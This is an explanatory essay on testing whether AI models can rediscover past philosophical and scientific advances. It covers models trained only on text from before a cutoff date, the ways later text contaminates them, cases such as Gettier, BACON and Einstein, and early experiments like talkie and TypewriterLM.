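# Testing AI philosophical ability by rediscovery of past advances

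## What is a rediscovery test, and why propose one for philosophy?

A rediscovery test measures whether an AI model can reach an important idea by its own reasoning. The tester picks a past advance, keeps it out of the model's training text, and then gives the model the problem that the advance solved. Most people who have proposed such tests had science in mind. The case for running them in philosophy is that philosophers can seldom check an answer against the world, so it may be hard to tell an AI that is bad at philosophy from one that is good at it.

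A tester could ask a language model trained only on text from before 1963 whether a justified true belief is always knowledge. Many philosophers of that time treated knowledge as justified true belief. On this account, a woman knows that her train leaves at noon if she believes it, the train does leave at noon, and she has good grounds for her belief. Any current chatbot will answer no and cite Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 counterexamples turned most epistemologists against the account, but this is evidence of little more than a good memory. The pre-1963 model can't have read Gettier's counterexamples, so if it answers no and supports the answer with a case in which someone's well-grounded belief is true only by luck, it has made a philosophical discovery, although a human made it first.

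### The parts of a test

A rediscovery test has a target, a cutoff, a model, a prompt, a grader and a comparison. The target is the advance the model has to reach, in this example the failure of the justified-true-belief account. The training data should contain nothing from after the cutoff, here the end of 1962. The other parts need more explanation, starting with how a language model is made.

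Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they gradually adjust a neural network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. Most of what a model can state about history or epistemology comes from this stage. But a model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers teach it to answer by training it further on examples of instructions and conversations, and often on ratings of its replies. The advance to be rediscovered can enter the training data at either stage, so using only old enough text in pretraining is not sufficient if the model is then post-trained on conversations written last year.

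This problem is called contamination, and it covers any route by which the target, or a strong clue to it, reaches the model before or during the test. Some routes are mundane, such as a library's scan of a 1950 book that comes from a 1980 reprint with a new introduction. Testers also can't simply trust the cutoff that a developer announces. Ai2, an American research institute, describes work by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, who found that a model's claimed cutoff often doesn't match what the model knows about particular topics, partly because even a recent crawl of the web is full of outdated pages. Those models' knowledge was older than their claimed cutoffs suggested. Knowledge newer than the cutoff is a bigger problem for a rediscovery test, but in either case testers need to examine the training data to find the real cutoff.

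The prompt can contaminate a test too. Asking "Is a justified true belief always knowledge?" already gives a hint, because "always" invites a search for exceptions, and part of Gettier's achievement was to think the question worth pursuing. *AI Like It's 1930* (Bilder, 2025) proposed an experiment with a model trained on text from before 1930, in which the researchers' prompts could not include any information, terminology or ideas introduced since the cutoff. This restriction is hard to follow for researchers who know the answer they are hoping for.

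A grader then decides whether the model's reply amounts to the target. The grader can be a specialist, a panel or another model, though a model is a cheap but lenient grader. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models produce counterexamples to proposed definitions of 20 concepts, work much like Gettier's. A model acting as judge accepted roughly twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did.

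Finally, the tester needs comparisons to interpret a result. One useful comparison is a model of the same design trained on modern text, such as the "modern twin" that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, built for their model of pre-1931 English. If the modern twin cannot follow Gettier's argument even when it is explained, then the old model's failure to invent the argument is no evidence about invention, because the model is simply too weak. To judge a success, the tester also has to count the misses, since a model that produces a thousand objections to a thousand accepted definitions will eventually produce Gettier's.

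### Why philosophy has no answer key

Many tasks need none of this apparatus, because a program runs or crashes and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Philosophy has no such check. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, a 2024 announcement with the research group AI Impacts, Owen Cotton-Barratt defined philosophy roughly as the attempt to find answers "by thinking things through, without the ability to observe answers". In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) gave a similar definition of conceptual questions. These have no ground truth that people can realistically access and no widely accepted method for resolving them, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a given compound causes cancer is not, even if the answer is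 hard to find.

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI and philosophy, illustrated the practical consequence in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) by comparing philosophy to drawing hands. Image generators of the time were notorious for drawing hands with six fingers. Developers got quick feedback on their repairs because anybody can see that a hand has six fingers, and they could always photograph more hands. Dai argues that philosophy is difficult for similar reasons, such as a scarcity of good training examples, but that developers have no comparable way to get more examples and can't easily tell how well a philosophical problem is being solved.

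The lack of feedback matters because people may come to rely on AI for philosophical work. For example, Cotton-Barratt suggests that a philosophical mistake might lead people to make wrong decisions about the consciousness and rights of AI systems. Carlsmith goes further in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, arguing that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them.

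Some philosophical work can be marked right or wrong. Cooper and colleagues hold that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, and one of their examples supports this. Someone claims to derive an "ought" from an "is" with this argument: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection sounds right but is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and one can report a belief without sharing it. The better objection is to the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three human raters scored the strength of the first objection at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, and all three gave the second objection full marks. Claude Opus 4,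 an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first objection 0.9.

So careful readers can agree on the difference between good and bad philosophy, at least in small, tidy cases. But a model that scores well against their ratings has shown only that it agrees with a handful of able people. Emery Cooper alone gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings in the dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that some subjectivity remains. If the raters share a blind spot, the model is rewarded for sharing it too, which is a serious defect if the aim is to find out whether a model could see something its contemporaries had missed.

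Some philosophers would reject the premise of this whole discussion. Timothy Williamson, as *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarises his view, holds that philosophy is one more science, which differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, an AI that can do the work of the natural and formal sciences should be able to do philosophy as well, and special tests look less urgent. The post's own author thinks Dai is more likely to be correct. A rediscovery test could supply some evidence here that neither side has: give the same models scientific and philosophical targets of similar difficulty, and see whether success in one goes with success in the other. (Matching the difficulty would be the hard part.)

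### History as an answer key

Cotton-Barratt's competition, which offered $25,000 in prizes, asked entrants what kinds of philosophy language models are well equipped to produce, how the trend compares with other tasks, and which methods of training or prompting help. He also suggested a way to answer these questions by asking what it would look like to develop a "science of philosophy", in which researchers test how well models think through new questions "with ground truth held back" and see empirically what is effective. He did not say in this one-line prompt where the ground truth would come from in a subject without observable answers.

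*Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk by the AI researcher Owain Evans, contains a possible reply, although Evans was mostly concerned with forecasting and scientific invention. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, which doesn't guarantee truth or insight, so a developer who wants good reasoning needs what Evans calls gold-standard examples for both training and testing. He names three sources: human judgment, algorithmic scoring and historical data. Having current humans judge the output is the usual practice in post-training, but some output is hard to judge. An algorithm can score a board game because the rules settle who has won. Philosophy has no scoring algorithm and its human judges disagree, so historical data is the remaining source.

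Evans proposes training "vintage models", language models whose training data stops at a chosen date. He suggests testing whether a model with a 1989 cutoff can reinvent ideas from the following 35 years that we know to be good, such as the web, quantum computing, blockchains and behavioural economics. He also suggests a cutoff of 1600, before Newton's laws and probability theory. One could also give such a model hints towards an insight and see whether it fills in the rest, or measure the probability it assigns to the text in which the insight first appeared. Evans lists no philosophical advances among his targets, but the method is not limited to science.

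A rediscovery test still relies on human judgment, since Gettier's paper counts as an advance because philosophers came to accept it. But their judgment is better than one a rater can make in fifteen minutes. A great many specialists reached it over decades, with every incentive to find a reply, and they had not seen the model's answer, so its fluent prose could not sway them. The grader then only has to decide whether the model's argument is the same as Gettier's, or near enough, and does not have to judge whether it is sound.

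The past advances might also help with other proposals for making AI good at philosophy. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for the research group Forethought, describes two. In the first, philosophers grade models for competence, the best of these models grade the next generation, and so on. In the second, proposed by Carl Shulman, researchers train many AIs on different principles of reasoning, find out which principles do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust the AIs trained on those principles to answer other questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about the rest. Researchers could use settled episodes in philosophy to look for that failure before relying on Shulman's plan.

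A rediscovery test is hard to run on people because nobody can verify a person's ignorance. A psychologist could put Gettier's question to students who say they have never heard of him, but a student may have sat through the lecture and forgotten it, or picked up from a friend the idea that lucky guesses don't count as knowledge. Once she has the idea, she can't set it aside on request. With a model, the tester can in principle search every document in the training data, train a second copy with one book added, and ask the same question a thousand times with no memory carried over between attempts. A search can still miss an idea in a text that never uses its modern name. Evans also worries about a "shadow of the future" on past data, because which old texts survive depends on what later generations cared about. He thinks leakage can be very low but never zero.

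### Four ways to withhold an answer

Evans and Bilder propose the most direct and most expensive design, which is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. Evans estimates that a strong model needs perhaps 50 trillion words and that training a state-of-the-art one costs more than $200 million. To get more training text, he suggests having another model paraphrase the old text, ideally a weaker model trained on the same period, so that the paraphrases contain nothing modern. He also suggests a cheaper method, which is to train on everything, with a date on each document, and then prompt the model for a particular year. He says this does not give a true vintage model, since the model has still been trained on later text.

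A second design keeps the model unchanged and uses targets newer than its training data. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024) did this with hypotheses from 51 chemistry papers, and *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) reports that 40 of the 103 hypotheses its system generated appeared in papers published after a fixed date. The training data may still contain the idea behind a paper, for instance from an earlier preprint. This design is also harder to use in philosophy, because philosophers usually haven't had time to agree on whether work that recent is an advance.

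Testers can also try to remove the target from a model that already has it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes deleting a result, along with its paraphrases, supporting lemmas and anything else that entails it, then asking the model to derive it again. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with well-known algorithms. The models failed to recover nearly half of them, though the researchers warn that the removal may be incomplete.

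Lastly, a tester can leave the knowledge in the model and disguise the problem so the model does not recognise it. In a small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model had to pick which of two rival accounts was the real reinterpretation in each of five episodes, three of them from the history of science. It was right 87% of the time when the names were left in and 48% of the time, about chance, when they were replaced. Disguise takes little work, but it may suit physics better than philosophy. A physicist can rename every quantity in an equation and leave the problem intact. Gettier's question is about knowledge, and anyone who answers it relies on a sense of when people would say that somebody knows something. Replacing "knowledge" with an invented word would remove that evidence.

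## Has anyone run a rediscovery test?

Researchers have been setting machines to repeat old scientific discoveries since the late 1970s. In philosophy, searches have found proposals but no completed test on a model whose training text stops at a historical date, though someone may have run one without publishing it. The scientific attempts are therefore the best available guide to the problems a philosophical test would face. In nearly all of them, the testers know the answer and may do part of the discovering themselves when they set up the problem.

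### Kepler's law from two columns of numbers

Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion, published in 1619, is that D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's average distance from the sun and P is the time it takes to complete one orbit. BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others, recovers the law with a few rules of thumb. If a quantity hardly varies, the program reports it as a law. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it computes their product.

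Three planets are enough to show the method. The distances below are multiples of the Earth's distance from the sun, and the periods are in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program divides one by the other. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant. The program needs no knowledge of astronomy for these steps. It also had no training text, so Kepler's answer could not have leaked in that way.

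Langley, Simon and colleagues describe many other cases in *Scientific Discovery* (1987), and in some the program did more than combine columns of data. One version received measurements of how light bends on entering various materials, which were identified only by name. It assigned each material a number, in effect its refractive index, which was a quantity it had not been given.

Simon believed that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving, a search guided by rules of thumb, and he looked for the same process in people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary distances and periods as two columns of figures, without saying what the figures measured, and recorded them thinking aloud. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Their methods resembled BACON's. Removing the labels made the problem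 harder to recognise for anyone who had learned the law at school, and later researchers have tried the same disguise on language models. The study also provides a human baseline, which most proposals for testing AI lack.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that BACON had skipped the hard part of the discovery, because its programmers gave it only the data the law needs, the planets' distances and periods. Kepler had far more to consider, much of it irrelevant or misleading. His early fame rested on a theory that the five regular solids, nested one inside another, fix the spacing of the planets, and few people of his time expected to find equations in nature. On this view, most of the discovery lies in recognizing that distance and period are the quantities to compare. Qin and Simon's participants, like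 BACON, started with those quantities already chosen for them.

History only partly supports the objection. Kepler was already comparing distances with periods in his first book, in 1596, but the formula he proposed was wrong. He needed another 22 years, and much better observations, to find the right one, so choosing the variables was not enough. A defender of BACON can also point to Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher who in 1885 took four measured wavelengths of light from hydrogen and found a formula that generates them. Balmer got his numbers from other people, much as BACON did, and physicists still credit him with a discovery.

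Langley later gave a different answer in *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery* (2000), which identifies five steps at which developers or users can influence what a discovery program does, and recommends such intervention as the best way to use the software. This is a reasonable reply if the aim is to do science with a computer's help, but it doesn't help a tester who wants to know what the computer can do by itself.

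In a philosophical test, concepts would take the place of the columns in BACON's data. Someone who asks a model trained only on pre-1963 text how luck bears on knowledge has already identified the variable that matters in Gettier's cases. The model still has to work out how the two are related, but that is closer to BACON's task than to Gettier's.

### Einstein as the target

Most of the recent proposals are based on Einstein's theories, which went well beyond the data of his time. In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not know yet, such as a modern equivalent of special relativity, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. He wanted "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed". His test would focus on finding the right questions, which BACON's programmers did for it.

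The pre-1930 experiment that Bilder proposed the same year has a wider range of targets, including inventions and movements in art and music. It is also easier for the model, which only has to help researchers recreate one of them, so much of a success could be due to the researchers.

The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. According to IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript of a 17 February conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, someone asked him what capability would convince him that a system was artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He said he would train a system with a knowledge cutoff of, say, 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought the systems available then clearly could not, and that success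 was still a few years away.

Hassabis repeated the idea at a summit in New Delhi that week, calling it the "Einstein Test", according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026). He added that current models solve what already exists and don't generate scientific hypotheses of this calibre. In October he shortened his AGI forecast to two or three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), where the test still has its 1911 cutoff.

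*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives a different version of Hassabis's proposal, in which the model gets all scientific knowledge from before 1901 and has to produce, with no outside hints, the work that Einstein published in 1905: special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and E = mc². This doesn't match the February transcript, which has a different cutoff, and the two cutoffs test different abilities.

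Einstein began working toward general relativity in 1907, when he realized while writing a review of special relativity that acceleration mimics gravity. Someone in a windowless rocket that is steadily speeding up feels pressed to the floor, just as they would if the rocket were standing on Earth. He included this idea in the review, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could have read the central physical idea of general relativity in Einstein's own words. It would still have to connect gravity with curved geometry and find the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915.

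The 1901 version withholds more, though it has a precursor problem of its own. Special relativity contains a formula for converting the time t of an event at position x into the time t′ on the clocks of an observer moving at speed v, where c is the speed of light:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The formula implies that a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light records eight hours while ten pass on clocks at rest. Einstein derived it from two postulates, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that they all measure the same speed of light. But Zahavy (2026) points out in *LLMs can't jump* that predecessors such as Henri Poincaré had already worked with the variable t′ and regarded it as fictitious. Einstein's radical step was to say that t′ is simply time, so a model could write down the formula without making his advance. Tests based on philosophical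 advances will probably often have this problem, since many such advances consist in taking a familiar claim more seriously than its author did.

### What counts as passing

In the most detailed version of the Einstein Test, the developers first hand over their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, and assembles the knowledge that was available before it. The system trains only on that material. The testers state the problem, such as the puzzling behaviour of light, and try not to emphasise facts whose importance became clear only later. If the system asks for the result of an experiment that was possible at the time, a second team looks it up or runs the experiment. The test ends when the system claims success, confidently gives a wrong answer, or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally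 equivalent to the historical one, or better.

Much of this would carry over to philosophy. Keeping the target secret would stop developers from preparing for it, but there may be few philosophical advances that specialists accept widely enough to use, so developers could guess the target after a few rounds. The research assistant would have less to do, because it could perhaps report how speakers of the period would describe an imagined case but couldn't settle the question with a measurement. The main obstacle is setting the pass mark. A mathematician can check whether two sets of field equations are equivalent by checking whether each follows from the other. There is no such check for two counterexamples to a definition of knowledge, which might make the same point without sharing a character, setting or sentence.

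An all-or-nothing pass mark is too crude even for physics. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found the correct measure of curvature, but they rejected it because they thought it failed to give Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. As Zahavy tells the story, they instead published ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning. Their assumption about what weak, unchanging gravity looks like was wrong, and they lost two years to the mistake. An all-or-nothing test would have failed Einstein in 1913, so a tester who wants to learn from a model's near misses needs to give partial credit.

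### Could a language model make the jump?

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts that a language model could pass. He starts from a diagram in one of Einstein's letters, in which a theorist jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them and checks those consequences against experience. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds a general pattern in many observations, deduction draws out what given premises imply, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain something surprising. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. He classes the jump to axioms as abduction, and holds that language models are structurally incapable of it.

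General relativity suits this argument because so little data pointed towards it. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration equals the pull gravity exerts on it, but Newton's theory already accommodated this. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce. Zahavy suspects that such a system would have patched Newton's theory with something like Vulcan and stopped there, because curved space complicates the theory before simplifying it.

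Zahavy also concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive the theory if given the physical assumptions that Einstein had by 1915. It might have caught the mistake of 1913 by dropping assumptions one at a time to see which caused the trouble. He also grants that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could have noticed that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, much as it might flag a bug in a program. But it could find that conflict without knowing which axioms would resolve it.

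Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had drawn a similar line in discussing BACON, between choosing what to reason about and doing the reasoning. Zahavy's claim that a language model can never cross that line is much less secure than the distinction, because his paper argues from a single historical case and reports no experiment. A model might be able to produce a new axiom even though the axiom can't be deduced from the old ones or read off a table of observations. People have written down many guesses and explanations, and a model that learns to predict such writing may learn to make guesses of its own. The Vulcan episode can also be used against his claim. Positing an unseen planet to explain a surprising orbit is abduction too, and the same reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. A model that proposed Vulcan would have made a sensible abductive guess, even though it was wrong.

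A tester could check Zahavy's claim by asking the same vintage model for Einstein's theory in two separate runs, supplying Einstein's assumptions in the first and only the physics of the day in the second. If Zahavy is right, a strong enough model will succeed in the first run and fail in the second.

If Zahavy is right, some philosophical targets should be easier than others. Gettier showed that an accepted definition of knowledge fails but didn't offer a replacement, so his paper is mostly an example of finding an inconsistency, which Zahavy thinks a machine might manage. Gettier still had to think up the cases, however. A new theory of knowledge would require a jump. For physics, Zahavy proposes connecting language models to simulations of the physical world, because Einstein's thought experiments drew on bodily experience of falling and riding. Such simulations seem unlikely to help anyone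 decide whether a lucky true belief is knowledge.

### A model trained on text from before 1900

Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) is the closest experiment so far to the test that Hassabis describes. Hla trained a language model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on about 22 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text from before 1900. Hla then tested the model on four physics problems.

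The model is very small for this test. Hla trained it on less than a two-thousandth of the text that Evans thinks a strong vintage model needs. A failure is therefore almost no evidence about whether language models can make discoveries, unless a model of the same size trained on modern text can at least follow the physics. A success would be more interesting, provided that the post-training conversations contained no modern physics.

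Post-training may also get in the way. Govindan Rangarajan, the director of the Indian Institute of Science, argued in his conversation with Hassabis that training on human ratings tends to pull a model toward the average. He was discussing scientific taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, and suggested that a model might learn it better as the apprentice of one master scientist. Hassabis agreed that taste is probably the hardest thing for a machine to mimic, and thought it would have to come from doing experiments. Neither offered data. But if Rangarajan is right about averaging, a vintage model could be able to produce an unorthodox idea and still give the conventional answer, because its raters preferred conventional answers. A tester could check this by giving the model the same problem before and after post-training.

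Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, use ordinary models instead and restate known discoveries without their technical vocabulary.

### The nearest thing in philosophy

Kelly Truelove's experiment with LucretiusGPT superficially resembles a philosophical rediscovery test. Truelove trained this language model on the writing of Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BC. Lucretius's one surviving work sets out the philosophy of Epicurus, who taught that pleasure is the highest good. Truelove asked the model about four modern thought experiments, which *AI As History of Philosophy Tool*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, lists as the experience machine, the teletransporter, the trolley problem and zombies. For each one, Truelove asked the model to explain the issue briefly in lay terms and then give the position Epicurus would have favoured.

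Robert Nozick's experience machine is an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you like while you lie unaware in a laboratory. He used it to argue against the view that only a person's experiences matter to how well her life goes. If that view were true, you would have every reason to plug in, but most people feel they have a reason not to. LucretiusGPT replied that Epicurus would probably refuse to plug in, because the machine offers "only the illusion of pleasure" and not real tranquillity, and because he valued a true understanding of nature.

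The reply can't count as a rediscovery, because its first sentence names Nozick and gives the title and date (1974) of his book. The model had plainly learned from modern text as well, and Lucretius was added to what it knew. The verse that Truelove had it write also suggests this, since it is in rhyming English couplets, whereas Lucretius wrote unrhymed Latin hexameters.

The experiment would not have tested rediscovery even if the model had known nothing of Nozick's machine, because the prompt described the machine and asked only for a reaction to it. There is also no fact to grade the reaction against, since Epicurus never considered the case and scholars can disagree about what he would have said. To test rediscovery, a tester would train a model on text from before 1974, ask whether anything besides a person's experiences makes her life go well, and see whether it came up with a case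 like Nozick's. Even then, the model might have read Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), in which the citizens take a drug to stay content, and a grader would have to decide how much of Nozick's idea was already in the novel.

The reply also makes a philosophical mistake by treating the pleasure in Nozick's machine as an illusion. The user really feels the pleasure, and only the events that seem to cause it are unreal. If the pleasure were fake, it would be easy to refuse, and refusing it would not show whether pleasure is all that matters. The model's other reason, that Epicurus thought peace of mind depends on understanding the world, is better, but it doesn't explain why a convincing appearance of understanding would not bring the same peace. The post described the answer as not bad but not that deep.

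Readers of the post disagreed about whether such answers have any philosophical value. Will Roberts called the reply "perfect bullshit", text that looks like an answer but was produced without concern for what Lucretius argued. Kenny Easwaran replied that a good objection is good whoever or whatever produced it, since philosophers judge arguments on their merits rather than on their author's authority. Easwaran has the better case about an argument's worth, but a rediscovery test is one of the few settings where an argument's origin does matter.

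Another reader, Rob Hughes, gave an example of how a model can appear to reason while repeating something familiar. He asked ChatGPT and Copilot how a man with a boat and a goat can cross a river. The man can row across with the goat in one trip, but both chatbots gave nonsensical answers, apparently because the question resembles a classic puzzle in which the man also has a wolf and a cabbage and can't leave certain pairs alone together. Hughes tested the chatbots about two years ago, and current models may well handle that question. It would still be useful to check a model like Truelove's by changing a famous thought experiment so that the famous answer no longer fits, and seeing whether the model gives it anyway.

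## Can a model be trained in ignorance of an advance?

Unlike LucretiusGPT, a true vintage model is trained only on old text. Several groups have trained one, and their models have almost no knowledge of what happened after the cutoff. But three of the groups looked closely for traces of later text, and all three found some. None of them has a test that could show whether a particular idea was in the training data. Training only on old text also makes a model less capable, because old text is scarce.

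### The largest vintage model so far

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues released talkie, the largest published vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its modern twin, trained on web pages with the same amount of computing, scores higher on standard tests. Removing the questions that are anachronistic for 1930 cuts that lead by about half, and the two models do about equally well on language understanding and numeracy. These results are encouraging for a rediscovery test, which depends more on reasoning than on general knowledge.

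Levine and colleagues hoped to release a successor in summer 2026 that would be about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. In mid-September they still described it on the project's page as a plan, and searches in October found no release.

Vintage models can be contaminated, although Levine and colleagues call them "contamination-free by construction". An early version of their own model, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The released version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Documents containing these facts got past a filter that Levine and colleagues had built to detect anachronistic words and phrases.

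### How later text gets in

The simplest way for later knowledge to enter the training data is through a misdated book. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. Nearly all of its 54 billion training tokens come from books in Harvard's library. An early version could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789. The catalogue may date a volume by the year its series started, so one from the late twentieth century can be listed as an eighteenth-century book. The model also knew that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from an annual report on mineral resources that began in 1882.

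The same mistake would ruin a test on Gettier. He published his counterexamples in *Analysis*, a journal that began in 1933, so a filter that relied on such a catalogue to keep only text from before 1963 could let in his paper. Leaving out every journal would be safer, but the model would then miss much of the debate Gettier was joining.

Some old texts have no date. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of Chinese writing from before 1840, built from collections that give at best a dynasty for each book. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557. As a result, the training data included very little from the two centuries before 1840 but some text from the twentieth century. On the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model sort the books using their titles,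 categories and opening characters. That model supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the training data.

A correctly dated book can still contain later writing, in its notes as well as in a reprint's introduction. One medical classic in Liu's second collection kept 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. This problem is especially likely in philosophy, because people keep reissuing old philosophers with commentary. Plato's *Theaetetus* considers whether knowledge is true belief with an account, and an editor's footnote to that passage might well mention Gettier.

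Transcription can also introduce modern knowledge into the training text. All of talkie's text had to come from physical pages, and the usual software for reading scanned pages makes many errors. Modern AI systems that read images are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts into the old text. The researchers are therefore building their own transcription system for historical documents.

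Later ideas can also enter a model during post-training. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to answer questions with examples drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, rate talkie's replies, and trained talkie to favour the kind it rated higher. Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and another Claude model. They admit that this shaped talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and the 7-billion-parameter version answered in lists afterwards.

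A modern judge could do more damage in philosophy, even without stating any modern facts. If it rated replies higher for testing a definition against an imaginary case, as many philosophers now would, Talkie would learn the method Gettier used, even if its training data contained none of his examples.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep later knowledge out of their post-training data by building every answer from the words of a text from before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. The researchers then trained a version of TypewriterLM to write questions, and the final set had 287,860 question-answer pairs. A modern model still chose which pairs were good enough to keep, so its preferences may have some influence on the data, but much less than when a modern model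 rates everything the vintage model writes.

### What tests of a cutoff can detect

Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM's cutoff in two ways. The first uses surprisal, which measures in bits how improbable a model finds a text. A text with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. They measured the surprisal of short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines, and divided it by the length of each description. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte (roughly, per letter) for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. A modern model showed no such rise over the same period.

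This is good evidence that most later history is missing, but the test can't detect a small leak. On the same events, talkie's surprisal rises by 41% after its cutoff, more than TypewriterLM's 30%, even though talkie's developers know that it was trained on text about the 1930s and 1940s.

The second test checks what the model can recall about an event and when it happened. A modern model first answered the questions, and only the 1,744 events it could answer about were kept. It then graded the vintage models' answers. To pass the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information not in the question. The better of TypewriterLM's two post-trained versions passed for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of later ones. If its training data had covered later events as often as earlier ones, it should have recalled far more of them, so the test rules out a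 large amount of later text in that data.

A small leak of later text is harder to rule out, because TypewriterLM also fails to recall most of the earlier events, and would probably fail to recall most events that appeared in only one or two misdated volumes. Talkie recalls much more, 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, yet it scored zero on later events by the strict standard despite its known contamination. Before post-training, talkie passed on only 2.9% of the earlier events, although it had already been trained on nearly all the text about them that it would ever see. A poor score can therefore mean that a model has trouble answering questions rather than that it lacks the knowledge.

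Asking a model directly can be just as misleading. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports that someone asked talkie whether a second world war was coming. Talkie said no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", even though it had learned some details of the Second World War.

Liu's main test controls better for differences between texts. It uses a history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that narrates events year by year from 1645 to 1911. Some years are harder for any model to predict, so Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprisal by a modern model's surprisal on the same passages. This ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase by a factor of 1.38. For other modern models, the factor is about 1.00.

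To check whether the missing sources caused the rise, Liu trained smaller models on different collections. One was trained on the same texts as Lüshi-1840, and another also had court records and books from after 1840, which added 2.7% to its training text. The extra text reduced the rise from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models were nearly identical on events up to the 1810s and began to differ in the 1820s, where the added court records start. The court records in the original collection end in 1820 because officials did not compile the next emperor's records until 1856. Lüshi-1840's cutoff for court history is therefore about twenty years before 1840.

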